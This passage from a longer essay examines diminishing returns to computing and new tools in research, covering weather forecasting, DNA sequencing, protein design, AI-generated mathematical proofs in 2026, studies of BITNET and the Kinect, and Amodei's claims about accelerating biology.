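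Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the accuracy of American government weather forecasts with the computing power used to make them. The average error in temperature forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a fall in error of about a third of a degree. Because computing power grew by about 48% a year, or tenfold every six years, the forecasts improved at a fairly steady pace.

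These returns diminish severely per unit of computing, as they do in AI's scaling laws. One reason is that halving the length, width and height of every box makes eight times as many boxes to calculate.

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in four other fields:

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
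| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |

The oil figure needs to be corrected for the easy wells running out. With a fixed amount of computing, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year. By these estimates, BP had to more than double its computing every year to keep its success rate constant. This result comes from one company because Thompson and colleagues had too little reliable data on three others.

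The last column probably gives computing too much credit. Computing power and accuracy both rose over the decades, but so did the number of satellites and the quality of the algorithms, and a simple comparison over time can't separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have run experiments showing that more computing improves results, but those experiments don't establish that computing accounts for 94% of the improvement.

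Temperature error also leaves out much of what forecasters do with extra computing. They can run a model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often it predicts frost. By the rule above, using 50 times as much computing on a single, more detailed forecast would reduce its error by about 0.6°F. With the 50 runs, a farmer could learn that the chance of frost tonight is 30%, which may be more useful when deciding whether to pick the crop.

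Forecasters now depend on more than 10,000 weather stations, 7,000 ships and 3,000 specially equipped aircraft to measure the atmosphere's starting state. They would also like to divide the atmosphere into boxes only a kilometre wide, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing. AI may reduce the computing that forecasting requires. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about forty years of past weather and needs far less computing for each forecast than a physical model does. People without a supercomputer can therefore make forecasts, but GraphCast still needs measurements of today's weather, and physical models helped produce the records it was trained on.

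### DNA sequencing

McCarty reports in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Simply reading more genomes for the same purpose as the first would have added little, because any two people's DNA is about 99.9% identical.

The remaining 0.1% became worth studying once researchers could afford to compare many people's genomes. They found thousands of mutations that cause disease, and they compared human DNA with that of Neanderthals. Later they used sequencing to measure things other than the genome. *On AI Infrastructure in Biology* describes a 2022 experiment that would have been too expensive at 2001 prices. Researchers used CRISPR to perturb genes across the whole genome, then sequenced more than two million single cells to see what had changed.

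Cheap sequencing turned one enormous project into a routine measurement for ordinary laboratories. The slow step is now working out what the DNA does. Hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes in *E. coli*, the microbe biologists have studied most, still have no known function. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the mice died soon after birth and the other 60% seemed entirely normal. Other proteins can sometimes do a missing protein's job, so scientists can't tell from even a complete list of genes what happens when one is missing.

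Writing DNA is still expensive. The price of making one letter fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10 by 2020 and has not fallen since. At that price, the letters of a human genome would cost $320 million to write, more than 400,000 times what they cost to read.

### Protein shapes

Cheap sequencing also helped make AlphaFold possible. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape by comparing the protein with related ones from many species, which it can do only because biologists have sequenced so many organisms. It learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. The laboratories had measured roughly 200,000, and by 2022 AlphaFold's developers had published predictions for more than 200 million.

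In protein structure prediction, Thompson and colleagues found the usual steady gains from exponentially more computing, but they could find computing figures for only five systems in about 200 publications. Their estimate of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 11 points, and AlphaFold's design improved while its computing power grew. The score also can't exceed 100, so returns on this task must eventually run out, however valuable the predictions are.

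Reliable predictions make it easier to work backwards from a desired shape to a protein that would fold into it. The biochemist David Baker's team has designed proteins that bind to germs or cancer cells, and others that help semiconductor material to grow. A computer can propose millions of such designs. To test one with 1,000 building blocks, a laboratory has to buy a piece of DNA 3,000 letters long for a few hundred dollars, insert it into living cells and extract the protein they make. The insertion can take up to a week. Testing therefore limits protein design much as it limits the search for new drugs.

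### Mathematics after the AI proofs

Computers beat people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and in 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy extrapolated that they would be better than people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but his prediction now looks too cautious.

In a test called First Proof, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that for seven of the problems, at least one system gave an answer that needed at most minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), by October AI could produce a decent new result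 within an hour with little or no help.

Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, says that people increasingly need no special expertise to get AI to solve an open mathematical problem. He adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with enormous amounts of computing.

Checking has become faster too, at least for proofs that computers can read. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major result. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed this one the next day. In software, people who use AI have run short of reviewers, whereas the checking of this proof was mostly automatic and the shortage appeared at the next stage.

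That stage is understanding the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Reading it would take more than eight years at 20 pages a day. The rival proof that a mathematician announced at the same time is less than 1,000 pages long.

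AI proofs can be hard to read as well as long. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, describes many AI solutions as cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, even when they contain important new ideas. Tao finds that AI often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the original ones. He also worries about proofs so polished that every step looks equally easy. Human authors' writing usually shows where they struggled, so readers know where to slow down. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* and finds a distinctive AI style that persists when the instructions change.

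Levent Doğan, a researcher quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. Tao expects AI's explanations to improve considerably. Other mathematicians think people will understand the new proofs within weeks, so that understanding, which used to come before the proof, will come after it.

Better explanations would help, but Cohn argues that nobody learns mathematics deeply by absorbing an explanation. People have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves. If he is right, human attention will limit understanding even when AI explains everything perfectly, because a hundred times as many well-written proofs would not increase the number of people available to read them.

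Outside mathematics departments, whether anyone needs to understand a proof depends on what the result is for. An engineer who needs to know only whether a formula is correct can use a proof that nobody understands. Cohn replies that people who lack understanding usually ask the wrong question, so a correct answer doesn't help them much. This is a good description of how people use mathematics now. But lack of human understanding would be less of an obstacle if AI systems learned to find the right question and build on each other's proofs. Mathematics could then advance while human understanding of it fell behind.

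### Deciding which mathematics matters

Solving a hard mathematical problem used to often produce a new technique, which students learned and other people found uses for. Cohn had tried for years to solve the problem for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal, and was glad when she solved it because her solution opened up work that he could join. Mathematicians could therefore judge each other by the problems they solved. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists warned that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It becomes a much worse proxy when proofs take little effort to produce.

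The returns on an existing task, such as proving theorems, can fall even if AI keeps solving harder problems. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) compares proofs to gold on the day someone discovers alchemy, when its price collapses although the metal itself hasn't changed.

Mathematicians have proposed several alternatives. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that mathematicians interpret and connect AI's results and repair errors in the existing literature. They would also judge job candidates more by talks and discussions and less by lists of papers. Tao thinks nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear, expert talk about it. Martin Hairer already traces AI's sources and rewrites the mathematics in his own words, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

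The old system of credit could slow this change. Cohn notes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing someone else's discovery than for making their own, even if they understand it better than the discoverer. The discipline therefore rewards discovery, which has become easier, and neglects the polishing that is now scarce. Tao wants to reverse this, and Cohn expects the norms to change, perhaps quickly.

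Someone also has to choose the problems. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) argues that if proofs take no effort to produce, the incentive to produce them disappears unless people select which questions are worth asking. Braverman argues that AI can help explore the possibilities but can't decide what matters to people. For mathematics as a human pursuit, that is true almost by definition. But AI might still be good at finding questions whose answers lead to better medicines or computers, since people can judge those answers by their results.

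### Diminishing returns in a field that is speeding up

Weather forecasting and protein folding both changed enormously, even though returns diminished on the task that researchers measured in each field.

Suppose the number of measurements a field can make rises a hundredfold every decade. Each tenfold increase adds one unit of progress on any question that researchers can already study, as in Thompson and colleagues' data. Researchers can study the first question with one measurement, a second with more than 100, a third with more than 10,000 and a fourth with more than a million. Everyone shares the data, so the same measurements serve every question.

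| Measurements | Progress on the original question | Progress on newer questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 million | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Progress on the original question stays at two units a decade, while total progress is three units in the first decade, five in the second and seven in the third. An economist who studied only the original question would estimate its returns correctly but miss more than half of the total progress over the three decades.

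Returns diminish even for the total. The first unit took ten measurements, while the last seven took almost 10 million. The field speeds up because the number of measurements grows faster than their marginal product falls, and because new questions keep arising.

Both conditions can fail. If the second question were the last one, total progress would settle at four units a decade. If the price stopped falling, as the price of writing DNA has, a fixed budget would buy the same number of measurements every year and progress would slow sharply. New questions also tend to need something besides the cheap input, such as a biologist who can interpret data from two million cells. The example also assumes that a unit of progress is equally valuable on every question, which no measurement can confirm.

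A task-based model can treat such questions as new tasks, but the modeller has to assume how often they appear and how much they are worth. Past data on the old task contain almost no information about either.

### Studies of what new tools do to research

Historical cases don't show what a field would have done without its new tool. Three studies come closer to showing this by comparing researchers who had a tool with researchers who lacked it or had less use for it.

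In *Restructuring Research* (2008), Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb studied BITNET, a network that let universities exchange messages and files in the 1980s. Using each American university's connection date and papers from seven leading engineering journals, they found that universities collaborated more after joining. Cheaper communication also changed who took part in research, as middle-ranked universities benefited most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones, especially those nearby.

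In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020), Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis studied how the Kinect affected research. Microsoft launched the device in 2010 as a games controller that tracks a player's movements. Programmers soon worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap replacement for specialised motion-sensing equipment. Researchers then produced more ideas, and their topics became more varied and moved further from their earlier work. The effect was stronger among those who had never published on motion sensing.

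The evidence on AI points the other way. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the study of 41 million papers mentioned earlier, found that scientists who used AI published more but on a narrower range of topics. They also received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. Yet there was 22% less engagement among the papers that cited AI-assisted research.

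The Kinect, a games controller, broadened research, while AI narrowed it. One likely reason is that the Kinect gave researchers new data, while most AI tools have needed large amounts of existing data, which drew scientists towards topics that already had plenty. If so, AI could bring diminishing returns sooner by concentrating them on the same topics. The pattern may not last, because most of the papers studied predate AI systems that can plan a project or design an experiment.

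### Amodei's claim about biology

Amodei thinks biology has roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include CRISPR, better microscopes, cheap sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

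How much that would speed up biology depends on the rest of the work. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and start arriving ten times as often. If the other half is separate and continues at its old pace, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs a major discovery and then an equally long period of ordinary work, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If everything else follows quickly from the discoveries, which is close to what Amodei believes, progress becomes ten times as fast.

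DNA sequencing supports the first part of Amodei's claim, because this single tool made many later discoveries possible. The 50% figure is harder to assess because he doesn't say how he measures progress, and dividing credit between a tool and its users is somewhat arbitrary when neither would have achieved much alone.

Amodei's case for a tenfold increase relies partly on the claim that most of these discoveries are independent, so many teams could pursue them at once. Some clearly are, but others build on each other. The experiment on two million cells needed both CRISPR and cheap sequencing, and AlphaFold needed decades of protein sequences and measured shapes. Amodei also notes that the scientific community often failed to support promising work, including early research on mRNA vaccines. That suggests funders' poor judgement held back progress as much as a shortage of ingenuity did,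 and a cleverer researcher could still have trouble getting money.

McCarty, replying to Amodei, agrees that general tools matter most. He thinks they come from a deeper understanding of cells, which biologists can get only through slow experiments. Human cells, for example, divide about once a day. Researchers in one laboratory took six months to discover that their project was failing because of a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. A very intelligent AI might have suspected the gasket much sooner, but a person or robot would still have had to notice the oily film in the dish.

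Improving a common technique can matter as much as inventing a new one. The United States has more than 500,000 life science researchers. If half of them spent 200 hours a year copying and inserting DNA, cutting that time by 10% would save five million hours a year. AI could contribute a great deal through such improvements even if major discoveries stayed rare.

### The technologies people forget

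Famous examples make it seem that new tools transform disciplines more often than they do, because people rarely write histories of the tools that didn't. Suppose scientists adopt 100 promising technologies and five of them transform a field. A historian who studies four of those five will find that every one opened new questions, but the chance that the next promising technology will transform a field is only about 5%.

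In the 1990s, drug companies adopted methods for making and testing chemical compounds in huge numbers, and many expected far more new medicines to follow. Testing became much cheaper, but the number of new drugs per researcher still fell over the longer period that Bloom and colleagues studied. The fall might have been worse without these methods, but they did not transform drug discovery as sequencing transformed genetics. Amodei acknowledges that mathematicians and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years have not had the transformative effect people first hoped for.

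The three studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Kinect's arrival in laboratories was a surprise, so researchers had not chosen their topics with it in mind. But Furman and Teodoridis chose to study the Kinect after many researchers had adopted it, and they could not have measured the effect of a device that nobody used. A fairer test would be to list new research tools when they first appear and follow all of them for twenty years.

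Mathematics in 2026 is also an example selected for its suitability to AI. Tao explains that AI companies concentrated on it because computers can check proofs, the work needs no physical experiments, and centuries of good mathematics are available in digital form. AI therefore had its most dramatic success in an unusually favorable discipline, and few others have all three advantages.
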